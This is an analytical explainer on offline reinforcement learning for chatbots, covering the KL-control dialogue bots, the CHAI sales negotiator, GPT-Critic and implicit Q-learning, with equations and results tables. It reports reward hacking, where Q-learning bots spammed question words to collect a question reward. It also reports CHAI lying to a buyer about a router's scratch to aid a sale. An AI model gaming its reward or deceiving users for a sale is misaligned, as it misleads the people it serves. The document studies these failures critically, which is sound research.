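Training a policy took about half an hour on one graphics card, compared with six hours for the supervised model. Jaques and colleagues report 2,000 epochs with 32 pairs per batch, but a network of this size could not have been trained on the whole log 2,000 times in half an hour. If an "epoch" here was a single batch, training each policy took about one and a half passes through the log.

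### Rewards from users' reactions

Most of the rewards come from the conversation text, because users seldom pressed the voting buttons. To measure sentiment, Jaques and colleagues ran each user's answer through DeepMoji, a network trained on tweets to predict which of 64 emojis fit a text. They weighted each emoji by hand and added up the weighted predictions. The laughter reward counts strings such as "ha" and "lol" in the answer. Length rewards count the words in the user's answer or the turns in the conversation, on the theory that people who enjoy a chat say more. Similarity rewards compare the bot's reply with the user's message, either by counting shared words or by comparing vectors that represent the sentences' meaning.

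The reward for questions is different because the bot can earn all of it without any reaction from the user. A reply earns 0.5 if it contains a question word such as "how" or "where", and another 0.5 if it contains a question mark. Jaques and colleagues included this reward because psychologists regard asking questions as part of good listening.

By 2020 Jaques and colleagues had computed 30 candidate rewards and checked which were higher for replies users had upvoted than for those they had downvoted. Conversation length failed this test. The eight in the combined reward were the user's sentiment and laughter, word overlap, sentence similarity, questions, positive sentiment in the bot's own reply, and two penalties for repetition, one within a reply and one across the conversation. Each had a weight of 0.10 or 0.15. They tried three sets of weights and picked one by chatting with the resulting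 bots.

An offline method suits experiments with new rewards because researchers can compute each reward on the old log and train another bot in half an hour, without collecting new conversations.

### The lowest of five estimates

Besides the KL penalty, the method has a second defence against false values. It relies on dropout, a technique that switches off a random fraction of a network's units (here 20 per cent) on each pass. Jaques and colleagues run the target network $M = 5$ times, with a different random selection $d_i$ switched off each time, and keep the lowest estimate:

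$$Q(s',a') = \min_{i=1,\dots,M} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a';\, d_i)$$

Taking the minimum of the five estimates lowers values most where the network's estimates vary most. If the estimates for a common token are 2.9, 3.0, 3.0, 3.1 and 3.1, the minimum of 2.9 is close to the average. For a token with little training data, the estimates might be 1, 2, 3, 6 and 8, and the minimum of 1 is well below the average of 4.

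*Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Human Preferences in Dialog* (Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2020), an intermediate version of the work, presents the use of dropout as a more efficient alternative to double Q-learning. The original BCQ of Fujimoto and colleagues trains two Q-networks and combines their estimates, giving more weight to the lower one, while the dropout method needs only one pretrained language model.

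However, the five passes share all their weights, so they make mostly the same errors. If every pass overestimates a token's value, the estimate stays too high.

The ratings show little benefit from the dropout minimum. In 2020, plain Q-learning scored 8.70 without it and 9.38 with it, a difference well within the margin of error. Jaques and colleagues credit the minimum with a modest improvement in fluency, but in their 2020 results fluency fell from 2.85 to 2.15, and the improvement was in the other four ratings.

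Too much pessimism can also hurt performance. *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* applied the same combination of a prior, Ψ-learning and the dropout minimum to nine Atari games. The method often started well, then failed as its value estimates diverged downwards. It played well on Enduro and Seaquest, where the estimates stayed stable. The benchmark involved little tuning and did not isolate the cause, but the dropout minimum may have contributed. If the minimum lowers the value by 0.1 too much at each step, the total underestimate can grow to 10 with the discount factor of 0.99 used for Atari, but cannot exceed 0.2 with the chatbots' 0.5.

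### BCQ for a vocabulary

For a fair comparison, Jaques and colleagues gave their discrete version of BCQ the same prior for sampling candidate tokens and the same dropout minimum as their KL-control method. This version lacks BCQ's adjustment step, which they suggest may be critical to good performance.

Jaques and colleagues attribute the BCQ bot's poor results to its Q-network, which never receives the prior's probabilities during training. Its values therefore drift away from realistic language, and it chooses badly among the candidates. Sampling makes this worse. Suppose 5 per cent of the prior's probability in some context lies on implausible tokens. Ten samples then have a 40 per cent chance of including at least one such token, and if the Q-network overrates these tokens, the bot will write one in up to 40 per cent of such contexts. In the 2020 ratings, the BCQ bot was the least fluent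 of all the bots but the most diverse of those trained with reinforcement learning, which Jaques and colleagues attribute to randomness.

*Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, whose lead author also devised BCQ, calls this version naïve, although Jaques and colleagues thank him for approving it. The benchmark's own discrete version replaces sampling with a threshold. It estimates the behaviour policy's probability for every action, and takes the maximum only over actions that satisfy

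$$\frac{\hat\pi_\beta(a|s)}{\max_{b}\hat\pi_\beta(b|s)} > \tau$$

With the benchmark's $\tau$ of 0.3, an action can be chosen only if it is more than 30 per cent as likely as the most likely action. In a language model, this would exclude the implausible 5 per cent in most contexts, however high their Q-values. It would also exclude many good but less common words, so $\tau$ would need adjusting.

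The threshold version also lacks the adjustment step, yet it beat KL-control on all nine Atari games, so the missing step is a weak explanation for the BCQ chatbot's poor results. On most games, though, it only matched the behaviour policy with the random moves removed, so it may have achieved little more than careful imitation. KL-control also had a less useful prior in the games, where it was estimated from the log itself, than in the chatbots, where it was a language model trained on far more data. The dialogue experiments did not include the threshold version, so they don't show which method suits text better.

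### How plain Q-learning exploited the question reward

The plain Q-learning bot, which had no penalty for diverging from the prior, learned to generate questions because they earned reward. Its output was almost entirely questions, and it used the maximum number of tokens in every sentence. When a user greeted it with "hey, what's up?", its answer began "where did you get??, that sounds so exciting. how do you work for you". Its reply to the user's next message was similar.

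Part of this behavior exploits the reward rule, which doesn't require a question to make sense or depend on the user's answer. But a reply gets the full reward with one question word and one question mark, so the further questions in the same reply added nothing. Overestimated values are a plausible explanation for them, since question words had led to reward elsewhere and the network could not learn from the log that repeating them was useless.

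The KL-control bots were trained with the same combined reward but still produced recognisable English. One of them answered the same greeting with "i hope you have a great day and i wish you the best". A KL-control bot trained on the question reward alone was also reasonably fluent, with a rating of 3.65 compared with 3.83 for the prior. KL-control penalises each token that is unlikely under the prior, so a string of question words incurs a large penalty, while an ordinary question incurs almost none and receives just as much reward.

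KL-control offers less protection against exploits that use common phrases. The KL-control bots, especially those trained to make users laugh, moved towards polite, cheerful and supportive phrases. Such phrases are common in ordinary conversation, so they are likely enough under the prior to avoid a large penalty. In the conversation above, the same bot went on to say "i'm so excited" twice in one sentence.

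### Ratings by new users

Ninety crowd workers gave 718 ratings in 2019, and 80 gave 600 in 2020. The 2020 workers each talked to seven or eight bots, for at least six turns per bot. They rated quality, fluency, diversity, relatedness (whether the replies fitted what the user had written) and empathy from 1 to 7, for a maximum total of 35.

| Model | Total, 2019 | Total, 2020 | Fluency, 2020 | Diversity, 2020 | Votes, 2020 | User reactions, 2020 |
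|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prior alone | 18.59 ± 1.76 | 16.03 ± 1.93 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 0.27 | −0.04 |
| Discrete BCQ | 10.58 ± 1.55 | 10.17 ± 1.29 | 1.49 | 3.22 | −0.07 | −0.20 |
| Q-learning | 11.91 ± 1.58 | 8.70 ± 0.97 | 2.85 | 1.15 | −0.16 | 0.01 |
| Q-learning with dropout minimum | 11.07 ± 1.82 | 9.38 ± 1.31 | 2.15 | 1.60 | −0.21 | −0.12 |
| KL-control with Q-learning | 13.98 ± 1.81 | 12.18 ± 1.59 | 2.88 | 2.65 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
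| KL-control with Ψ-learning | 14.67 ± 1.82 | 11.30 ± 1.63 | 2.73 | 2.30 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

The ± figures are 95 per cent confidence intervals, based on 45 ratings per bot in 2019 and 40 in 2020. The last two columns give the users' votes and the rewards computed from their reactions, in standard deviations above or below the average.

The 2019 total for Q-learning, printed as 11.91, is probably a misprint, because its five component ratings add up to 10.92 and the other rows add up correctly. A total of 10.92 would strengthen the case for KL-control and would mean that the dropout minimum made almost no difference that year either.

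In both years the KL-control bots, taken together, had significantly higher totals than the Q-learning and BCQ bots in an analysis of variance ($F = 7.328$, $p < 0.005$ in 2020). Comparisons between individual bots are less certain. The 2020 gap between Ψ-learning and discrete BCQ is 1.1 points, which is smaller than either bot's margin of error. Ψ-learning scored higher than Q-learning with the same prior in 2019 and lower in 2020, by less than a point each time, so the ratings do not favour Ψ-learning. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which the prior provided most of the protection and the soft backup added little.

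Users rated the prior alone, with no reinforcement learning, far higher than every one of these bots. The 2019 preprint acknowledges in a footnote that the bots' quality ratings did not improve on the prior's, and the 2020 paper reports the prior's scores. The prior led the best KL-control bot by 3.9 points in 2019 and 3.85 in 2020, margins about as large as KL-control's lead over plain Q-learning.

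### Poor rewards or poor learning?

One explanation is that KL-control worked as intended but the rewards were wrong. In 2020, users responded to the Ψ-learning bot with more of the sentiment, laughter and similar signals that the rewards measured than to any other bot in the table, but they rated it 4.7 points below the prior and voted for its replies less often. A bot trained only to express positive sentiment itself is an even clearer example. Among the single-reward bots, it drew the best user reactions by this measure but received the lowest total rating, 12.05.

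The rewards had passed a test against users' votes, but that test used replies from the 40 older bots, none of which had been trained on this combined reward. Among those replies, cheerfulness may well go with good conversation. That connection can disappear once a bot is rewarded for cheerfulness, and the old log contains no evidence of this.

The rewards cannot fully explain the bots' poor results, however. The two penalties for repetition made up 30 per cent of the combined reward, and a bot fully controls whether it repeats itself. Yet the bots trained with reinforcement learning repeated themselves more than the prior did. They may have given up this part of the reward to gain more of another, but weak learning is at least as plausible an explanation. Jaques and colleagues suspect that the small log led the bots to concentrate on a narrow range of conversations that had earned high rewards.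 Diversity accounts for 1.4 points of the 3.85-point gap between the better KL-control bot and the prior in 2020.

Fluency accounts for almost another point of the gap, although the KL penalty is meant largely to preserve it. The penalty did limit divergence from the prior throughout training, whereas with plain Q-learning the divergence grew quickly and kept growing. But fluency would still be expected to fall if the values of unlogged tokens drifted, because the training target includes the prior only for logged tokens.

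The comparison among the trained bots is also biased towards KL-control, because when the starting model is better than anything training produces, a method can win by changing that model less. The total ratings therefore cannot establish that KL-control optimises rewards better than its rivals. The users' reactions are better evidence on this question, and they favoured KL-control in 2020. In 2019, however, reactions to the Ψ-learning bot scored 0.03, the same as those to Q-learning with the dropout minimum. Neither year's figures have confidence intervals.

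There is better evidence that KL-control can produce a specific, measurable change in behaviour. When Jaques and colleagues trained a bot to write more positively, its conversations with new users were more positive than those of the prior and those of the enlarged network, whose supervised training had included sentiment. This may be enough for a company that wants a polite bot and accepts somewhat duller conversation.

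Outside dialogue, Jaques and colleagues tested the method on two simple control problems, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm. Over 50 trials per condition on the pole task, it consistently beat plain Q-learning, imitation, discrete BCQ and the policy that had collected the data. Its advantage over imitation was clearest when that policy often acted at random. These tasks have few possible actions, so the results are little evidence of how the method performs with a vocabulary of 20,000. Results on Atari were less favourable, so the method's success does not extend to every game.

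The 2020 tables also omit an obvious baseline, a bot trained without Q-values, by ordinary supervised learning on the replies that earned the most reward. Without that comparison, it is unclear whether estimating the value of each token worked any better than imitating the best replies in the log.

### User sentiment and manual votes

Jaques and colleagues could use the log with any number of rewards, so they also trained bots of both network sizes on one reward at a time. All of these bots used KL-control, Ψ-learning and the dropout minimum.

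| Reward | Total, larger network | Total, smaller network |
|---|---|---|
| Manual votes | 13.00 ± 1.65 | 14.53 ± 1.96 |
| User sentiment | 15.40 ± 1.49 | 14.40 ± 2.25 |
| User laughter | 12.98 ± 1.60 | 14.28 ± 1.96 |
| Bot questions | 14.71 ± 1.63 | 14.05 ± 2.14 |
| Conversation length | 13.57 ± 1.84 | – |
| Words in user's answers | 13.70 ± 1.44 | – |
| Word overlap | – | 14.60 ± 2.00 |
| Bot sentiment | – | 12.05 ± 1.91 |
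| Avoiding repetition | – | 15.48 ± 1.97 |

With the larger network, the bot trained on user sentiment scored highest, 2.4 points above the one trained on manual votes. Jaques and colleagues conclude that signals in the text are a more scalable source of feedback than votes, because every answer has a sentiment but few replies receive a vote. They are right about the quantity of feedback. The 2.4-point difference would be just significant if this had been the only planned comparison, but sentiment was the best of eight rewards, and the highest of eight scores is often high partly by chance.

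The smaller network did not reproduce the gap. The bot trained on votes scored 14.53 and the one trained on user sentiment scored 14.40. Jaques and colleagues still describe user sentiment as yielding the highest quality, but this is true only for the single question about quality, where it scored 2.60 and votes scored 2.53. With margins of about half a point, that difference is not meaningful. Training on votes did not earn the bot more votes in either experiment, which supports the view that the signal was too sparse to learn from.

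Of the smaller network's reward-trained bots, the one trained to avoid repetition had the highest total, 15.48, about half a point below the prior's 16.03. Its reward requires no feedback from users, and it addressed the most visible fault of the bots trained on the combined reward. All the smaller network's single-reward bots also scored above the Ψ-learning bot trained on all eight rewards together, which scored 11.30. This is weak evidence that combining the rewards did harm, because the larger network does not show the same pattern. Its combined-reward bot scored 14.67, and only two of its single-reward bots did better. Different workers may also have rated the two sets of bots, since 600 ratings, at 40 per bot, would fit one group of 40 workers rating seven bots and another group of 40 rating eight.

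Jaques and colleagues still relied on explicit votes to decide which of the 30 candidate rewards to optimise, so even the bots trained on the sentiment of users' reactions depended on them. A few hundred votes can be enough to compare average scores for 30 rewards, which is easier than using the same votes to train a Q-network to choose each next token from 20,000 options.

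## Scoring whole replies, 2022: CHAI and utterance-level critics

A Q-network's task is easier if it only has to choose between finished replies. A language model generates a few candidates, the Q-network scores each one, and the bot sends one of them. Researchers usually call such a network a critic, because it scores text but doesn't generate it. In the chatbots of 2019 and 2020, the Q-network generated the text, so errors in its values damaged the grammar. If a critic scores the candidates badly, the bot still sends a sentence that is plausible under the language model.

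Errors also have fewer opportunities to build up. If they again have a standard deviation of 1, the best of five candidates looks better than it is by about 1.16 on average. Over the six replies of the earlier sales conversation, this bias adds up to about 7, while a maximum over 20,000 tokens at each of 180 positions could add up to about 720. The real difference is probably smaller, because this calculation keeps the earlier one's strong assumptions. It also assumes that a critic judges a whole reply as accurately as a single token.

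### How CHAI learns from the log

CHAI, the sales chatbot from the first example, works this way. Verma and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 medium, a general-purpose language model, on bargaining dialogues about 6,682 advertisements. They replaced the prices in the dialogues with a placeholder, so the model learned to write templates that the program could fill with any price. They also turned the game's formal moves into the one-word messages "offer", "accept" and "reject", so the language model proposes these moves too. Each action consists of a text, a price and a type of move.

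For every transition in the log, the language model wrote five alternative replies in advance. The critic then learned from the logged transitions with the target

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{a_1,\dots,a_N \sim \mu}\left[\max_{i} Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a_i)\right]$$

The proposal distribution $\mu$ draws its text from the five stored replies and its price uniformly from 70 to 100 per cent of the previous offer, which is roughly how the human sellers behaved. This is BCQ's sampling idea without the adjustment step. Gibberish that the critic would greatly overrate affects the target only if the language model happens to write it. Storing the replies also avoids running GPT-2 at every update.

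The critic is a small network with two hidden layers of 256 units. It receives two averages of GPT-2's internal vectors, one for the conversation so far and one for the conversation with the candidate reply added, along with separate numbers for prices and types of move. The averages cover the whole transcript, including the advertisement, so a ten-token reply in a 200-token transcript contributes only 5 per cent of the average. Two differently worded replies may therefore produce almost the same averages, while a change in price shows clearly in the separate numbers. The critic may have learned more about prices than about wording, but the experiments do not separate their effects.

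In a live conversation, the language model writes five new replies and the program draws five prices, making 25 combinations. Verma and colleagues found that always sending the highest-scoring combination gave the conversations little variety, so they sample from a softmax over the Q-values, which weights each combination by $e^{Q}$.

With this reward, the softmax responds weakly to price and strongly to risk. Raising the price by a tenth of the list price adds one point, which makes a combination 2.7 times as likely. If the buyer would accept any of five prices from 75 to 95 per cent of the list price, the bot would ask for about 89.5 per cent on average, although the buyer would have accepted 95. But raising the risk of rejection by 10 percentage points lowers the expected reward by nearly three points, because a rejection means losing the sale and receiving the penalty of 20. This makes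 a combination about 19 times less likely.

Sampling candidate replies from a language model and choosing one with probability proportional to $e^Q$ also approximates a policy proportional to $p(a|s)\,e^{Q(s,a)}$. This policy has the same form as the G-learning policy, but over whole replies instead of tokens. The approximation becomes exact only as the number of candidates approaches infinity, and with five candidates the error is large.

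### How far five candidates can move a policy

A reply that the language model writes with probability $p$ appears among $N$ candidates with probability at most $Np$, so even a badly wrong critic can make it at most $N$ times as likely. In the earlier KL-control example, a false value raised a token's probability from one in a million to two thirds. With five candidates, a reply that rare would appear at most five times in a million.

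There is a similar limit on the KL divergence from the language model. Rank all possible replies by the critic's score and let $u$ be a reply's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. For a single random reply, $u$ is uniformly distributed, if ties are negligible. For the best of $N$ independent replies, it has the density $N u^{N-1}$, so the divergence is

$$\int_0^1 N u^{N-1} \log\left(N u^{N-1}\right) du = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

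For five candidates, this is 0.81 nats (natural-log units), and for 100 it is 3.6. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the formula, which many papers have treated as exact, is only an upper bound. The bound is close to the true divergence when the model rarely writes the same reply twice. In the paper's counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, and the true divergence never exceeds 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as the number of candidates increases. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) proves the same bound in a different way and extends it to other measures of divergence.

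CHAI's 25 combinations contain only five texts, so the limit of 0.81 applies to its wording. The limit also holds for softmax sampling, because that is equivalent to adding random noise to each score and taking the highest. CHAI probably stays below the limit, since stock replies such as "Great!" are likely to appear more than once among the five.

The same technique offers much less protection when applied to individual tokens. Picking the best of ten candidates for each token allows a KL divergence of up to 1.4 nats per token, or 42 nats over a 30-token reply. This may help explain why Jaques and colleagues' discrete BCQ chatbot was the least fluent in their study, even though it also sampled its candidates from a language model.

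The limit restricts good changes as much as bad ones. If a reply that would save the sale has a 1 per cent probability, it appears among the five candidates about 5 per cent of the time, and even a perfect critic cannot choose it more often. Raising that to 63 per cent would require the bot to write 100 candidates per turn. Beirami and colleagues also show that the best of $N$ replies beats a fresh reply from the same model in at most $N/(N+1)$ of comparisons, or 83 per cent for five candidates. The critic's own scores decide those comparisons, so the win rate on actual quality may be lower.

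As with the BCQ chatbot, common faults still reach the user. If the critic overrates a false claim that appears in 5 per cent of the language model's replies, the bot may make that claim in up to 23 per cent of its turns.

### Three versions and five simulated buyers

Verma and colleagues tested three versions of CHAI. CHAI-prop uses only proposal sampling. CHAI-CQL adds the conservatism penalty described earlier, which lowers the values of replies that are not in the log. CHAI-BRAC, named after an earlier offline method called behaviour-regularised actor-critic, replaces the uniform price rule with a small network that outputs a normal distribution over prices. Training maximises the Q-values of the network's proposed prices minus a KL penalty for moving away from a distribution fitted to past offers.

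CHAI-BRAC also has a different training target, the average Q-value over prices from the network and replies from the language model. It therefore takes no maximum over wording during training and chooses between texts only in conversation with a buyer.

None of the three CHAI versions uses the dropout minimum from the 2019 chatbots. *Dialogue Evaluation with Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does, taking the lowest of $K$ dropout passes as the critic's estimate. Its critic can also take the user's goal as an input, because it only evaluates a dialogue policy and is not needed when the policy runs. CHAI's critic can't be given the buyer's limit in the same way, because it has to work during the negotiation, when that limit is still secret.

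The simulated buyers came from a 2018 system by He He and colleagues, which chooses a type of move and then retrieves a suitable sentence. Three were trained with reinforcement learning, one rewarded for a good price, one for a fair price and one for a long conversation. The fourth followed fixed rules and split the difference between offers, and the fifth, the "stingy" buyer, conceded only a quarter of the difference. Each seller negotiated 200 times with each buyer. Revenue is the average sale price as a share of the list price, counting a failed sale as zero. The last column, calculated from the other two, gives the average reward under CHAI's training rule if every failed negotiation counts as a rejection.

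| Seller | Sales | Revenue | Revenue, stingy buyer | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CHAI-prop | 81.9% | 0.65 | 0.39 | 2.9 |
| CHAI-CQL | 88.7% | 0.67 | 0.49 | 4.4 |
| CHAI-BRAC | 79.8% | 0.65 | 0.38 | 2.5 |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2 alone | 32.9% | 0.21 | 0.27 | −11.3 |
| Retrieval, trained for price | 42.4% | 0.42 | 0.00 | −7.3 |
| Retrieval, trained for fairness | 72.8% | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.0 |
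| Retrieval, trained for length | 80.4% | 0.66 | 0.37 | 2.7 |

CHAI-CQL closed significantly more sales than the retrieval seller trained for length, the strongest rival overall, but its revenue was not significantly higher. These are averages, and results varied widely between buyers. The retrieval seller trained for fairness earned more than CHAI-CQL from three of the five buyers, but sold nothing in 200 attempts to the buyer trained for fairness. CHAI had no comparable failure with any buyer. Unlike the retrieval system, it also needed no hand-written categories of moves.

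The three versions performed similarly, and Verma and colleagues conclude that the choice of offline method matters far less than combining a pretrained language model with a critic. That is a fair reading of the revenue figures. The candidate replies were already plausible, so the extra penalties had few badly wrong value estimates to correct. CHAI-BRAC's result also suggests that taking a maximum over replies during training added little.

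Their conclusion fits the sales figures less well. CHAI-CQL closed about 7 percentage points more sales than CHAI-prop, a gap of about four standard errors over 1,000 negotiations each. Because CHAI's reward penalizes rejections heavily, the extra sales added about 1.5 points of reward per negotiation. Most of the gain came from the rule-based and stingy buyers, the two that were hardest for CHAI. Retraining the critics from different random seeds could change the gap, but the conservatism penalty may well have helped.

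The large lead over plain GPT-2 is harder to interpret. CHAI adds both a critic and a rule that keeps proposed prices close to the previous offer. In one example, a buyer asked to rent a flat for $3,000 and plain GPT-2 offered it for $2,200. A price rule might prevent this mistake without any learned values. The comparison doesn't include a seller that chooses at random from the same replies and prices as CHAI.

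### A reward for revenue that earned the least

Verma and colleagues also trained CHAI with five different rewards and ran each version 50 times against the rule-based buyer. In one version, the reward was ten times the sale price, with no penalty for a rejection, so it was proportional to the revenue in the test. This version had the lowest revenue of the five, 0.29, and made a sale in only 34 per cent of negotiations. Its average asking price was 96 per cent of the list price.

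With accurate Q-values, that version should have earned the most. The critic may have overestimated how often buyers accept high prices, or its estimates may have been right for the crowd workers in the log but wrong for a simulated buyer that bargains differently. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

The standard penalty of 20 for a rejection raised revenue to 0.51, and a larger one raised it to 0.68, with sales in 90 per cent of negotiations. A heavy penalty makes the bot more cautious, so it may have offset an over-optimistic critic. Changing the reward affected revenue far more than switching between the three offline methods.

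### Sixteen human buyers

Sixteen volunteers, with an average age of 24, each negotiated twice with CHAI-prop, plain GPT-2 and the retrieval seller trained for price. They rated every conversation from 1 to 5 on four questions.

| Rating | CHAI-prop | GPT-2 alone | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 4.31 | 4.06 | 3.56 |
| Coherence | 3.91 | 2.66 | 2.47 |
| Staying on topic | 4.16 | 3.63 | 3.09 |
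| Human-likeness | 3.47 | 2.50 | 2.13 |
| Total | 15.84 | 12.84 | 11.25 |

All four ratings differed significantly between bots. In the study by Jaques and colleagues, users had preferred the untrained prior to every chatbot in the main comparison, but here people preferred the bot with learned values to the language model alone. CHAI kept the language model's fluency because it did not change the model that generated the sentences. Its advantage was largest in coherence, which unreasonable offers would reduce, so the price rule may explain part of this advantage too.

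The study recorded whether people bought and at what price, but the published comparison contains only the ratings, so it does not establish that CHAI gets better prices from people. The retrieval seller in the study was also the weakest of the three in the simulations.

CHAI's polite replies were sometimes false. In one conversation, it told a buyer that a wireless router had a small scratch on the front. When the buyer later offered $10, it replied that the router was in excellent condition, and when the buyer mentioned the scratch, it denied it. Verma and colleagues acknowledge that CHAI's objective does not encourage truthfulness without additional terms.

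The falsehoods can come from the language model, since plain GPT-2 also produced a reply to the prospective tenant saying that the rent included utilities, which contradicted the advertisement. But a critic trained on sale prices will favour a false statement if it predicts that the statement will help the sale. Verma and colleagues expect that better rewards could solve the problem more directly than changing the training data. If a reply is about a scratch that the advertisement doesn't mention, though, such a reward would have no facts to check it against.

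### GPT-Critic: training on the selected replies

Even after training, CHAI has to generate and score several replies at every turn. In *GPT-Critic*, Jang, Lee and Kim (2022) instead used a critic to rewrite the training data, so the final bot could answer without one. They worked with MultiWOZ, a collection of conversations in which one person helps another find hotels, restaurants and trains. An accompanying program checks whether the helper found something suitable and answered every request.

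Jang and colleagues begin by fine-tuning a small version of GPT-2 on the conversations and training a critic with the target

$$r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\phi}(h',a')$$

Here $h'$ is the next conversation history and $a'$ is the reply the helper actually gave. The critic estimates the value of the behaviour already in the data, because the target contains no maximum and no generated reply. GPT-2 then writes five candidates for each turn, and the one with the highest Q-value replaces the original reply. The program recalculates the rewards for the revised conversations, and ordinary supervised training on them produces the next model. The procedure can then repeat with the new data.

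GPT-Critic tries to repair failed conversations, which simple filtering would discard. Jang and colleagues prove that choosing the best of $N$ samples never makes the policy worse, and neither does increasing $N$. The proof assumes correct Q-values, which a trained critic can only approximate.

The checking program makes this problem easier than bargaining because it can give a new reply its true reward. If the critic overrates a reply in one round, the next round's data can correct the error. CHAI had no such check, since only a buyer could have revealed whether an unlogged reply would lead to a sale.

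The correction is incomplete because GPT-Critic changes a reply but keeps the user's next message the same. This may do little harm in a hotel search, since the user will usually still want the same room on the same night. In a negotiation, however, the buyer's old answer could make no sense after a different offer.

Repeating the procedure also lets the policy move further from the first model than a single choice among five replies would. If the critic ranked replies the same way in every round and each new model learned its data perfectly, three rounds would be equivalent to picking the best of 125 samples from the first model. The limit on the KL divergence would rise from 0.81 to 3.8 nats. The policy could improve more, but errors in the critic could also do more damage.

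*GPT-Critic* describes its method as "essentially free from the issue of diverging from human language" because it learns from sentences the pretrained model generates. This argument is strongest for the first round, because later candidates come from models trained on selected text. If the critic repeatedly selects sentences with the same fault, that fault can become more common.

GPT-Critic's gains on MultiWOZ were modest. *Fantastic Rewards and How to Tame Them* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) lists a combined score of 101.13 for GPT-Critic and 98.56 for UBAR, the GPT-2 system on which it builds. The combined score adds BLEU, a measure of similarity to the human replies, to the average of two success rates. GPT-Critic completed all of the user's requests in 76.6 per cent of dialogues, compared with 74.4 per cent for UBAR. BLEU also rose slightly, from 17.61 to 17.83, so GPT-Critic succeeded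 more often without its wording becoming less like that of the human replies.

Feng and colleagues started from a similar score and improved on it more, without a long-term critic. They trained a model to give each turn its own reward, so that the totals ranked whole dialogues in the right order, and used these rewards as weights in supervised training. In their main comparison, their starting system scored 97.78 and the best version trained this way scored 106.40. Adding a direct update towards higher reward brought the best score there to 106.83, and giving that update more weight raised it to about 107.2. They set the update's discount factor to zero because a separate action-value network could make training unstable and needed more computation.

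Ten people read replies to 50 turns and rated the new system above GPT-Critic for fluency and appropriateness. The two systems use different pretrained models, so the results do not isolate the effect of leaving out the critic. But on this task, the reward for each turn already reflected whether the whole dialogue succeeded, so a long-term value estimate had less to add.

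## Implicit Language Q-Learning, 2022: how it works

CHAI and GPT-Critic limited the damage from false values by letting the critic choose only among replies written by a language model. Snell and colleagues went back to choosing one token at a time, and kept false values out of training by building the targets only from tokens in the log. Their method, Implicit Language Q-Learning (ILQL), adapts implicit Q-learning (IQL), which Kostrikov, Nair and Levine (2021) introduced in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Implicit Q-Learning* and tested on simulated robots.

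### From the average action to the best logged one

The simplest way to avoid unlogged actions is to replace the maximum in the Q-learning target with the next action in the log, $a'$:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s',a') \sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma\, Q_{\bar\theta}(s',a') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

GPT-Critic's critic learns from a target of this kind, known as SARSA after state, action, reward, state, action. The average of the targets minimises a squared loss, so $Q$ becomes the value of the behaviour policy. Favouring the actions with the highest values then improves on that policy once. Researchers call this a single-step method. Some versions skip bootstrapping and learn from the observed returns.

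A single-step method is weak because its values reflect the mistakes people made later. If most sellers in the log spoil a promising negotiation, the message that led to it gets a low value, even though a better seller could have closed the deal. Kostrikov and colleagues use an expectile to estimate the value of the best action that the behaviour policy might take, as in BCQ's rule for small problems, but without searching for that action.

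The $\tau$-expectile of a random quantity $X$ is the number $m$ that minimises an asymmetric squared loss:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[L_2^\tau(X - m)\right], \qquad L_2^\tau(u) = \left|\tau - \mathbb{1}(u<0)\right| u^2$$

An outcome above the estimate $m$ has weight $\tau$ and one below it has weight $1-\tau$. At $\tau = 0.5$ the weights are equal and $m$ is the ordinary average. At $\tau = 0.9$ an outcome above $m$ counts nine times as much as one below it, which pulls $m$ upwards.

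Suppose that in some context the logged action has a Q-value of 0 with probability 0.9 and a Q-value of 10 with probability 0.1. The loss is lowest where the upward and downward pulls balance:

$$\tau \times 0.1 \times (10 - m) = (1-\tau) \times 0.9 \times m$$

The solution is 1 at $\tau = 0.5$, 5 at $\tau = 0.9$ and about 9.2 at $\tau = 0.99$. As $\tau$ increases, the estimate approaches the maximum of 10, although computing the loss never requires comparing actions or evaluating one that is absent from the dataset.

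Unlike a true maximum, an expectile depends on how often people took the good action. If that action's probability were 0.001 instead of 0.1, the estimate at $\tau = 0.9$ would fall from 5 to 0.09. This is useful when a rare high value is an error, but it also means that a rare piece of good salesmanship barely raises the estimate.

Kostrikov and colleagues prove that, with exact values, the estimate rises with $\tau$, never exceeds the best value available from logged actions, and converges to it as $\tau$ approaches 1. A very high $\tau$ makes the loss harder to optimise, so they tune it for each kind of task. They say quantiles, which come from an asymmetric absolute loss, would also work. But expectiles did somewhat better and need only a small change to the usual squared loss.

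### Why there are two value functions

Putting the asymmetric loss directly into the SARSA objective would overvalue actions that sometimes turn out well by luck. In the phone sale at the start, the seller could ask 100 dollars for a certain 7.4 points, or 120 dollars for an 80 per cent chance of 8.9 points and a 20 per cent chance of losing 20. The 120-dollar offer is worth only 3.1 points on average, but its 0.9-expectile is 8.1 because the asymmetric loss gives little weight to the buyers who walk away. A seller who relied on that figure would always ask 120 dollars, even though asking 100 is better on average.

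IQL therefore learns $Q$ and $V$ separately. The state value $V_\psi$, with its own parameters $\psi$, is an expectile over the logged actions:

$$L_V(\psi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a) \sim D}\left[L_2^\tau\left(Q_{\bar\theta}(s,a) - V_\psi(s)\right)\right]$$

The Q-function then uses an ordinary squared loss, which averages over whatever happens next:

$$L_Q(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s') \sim D}\left[\left(r + \gamma V_\psi(s') - Q_\theta(s,a)\right)^2\right]$$

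In the example, $Q$ settles at 7.4 for the cautious offer and 3.1 for the bold one. If the logged sellers made each offer half the time, $V$ at $\tau = 0.9$ is about 7.0, compared with an average of about 5.3 and a maximum of 7.4. $V$ is weighted toward the seller's better offer, but the $Q$ values it is built from still average over the buyer's possible answers.

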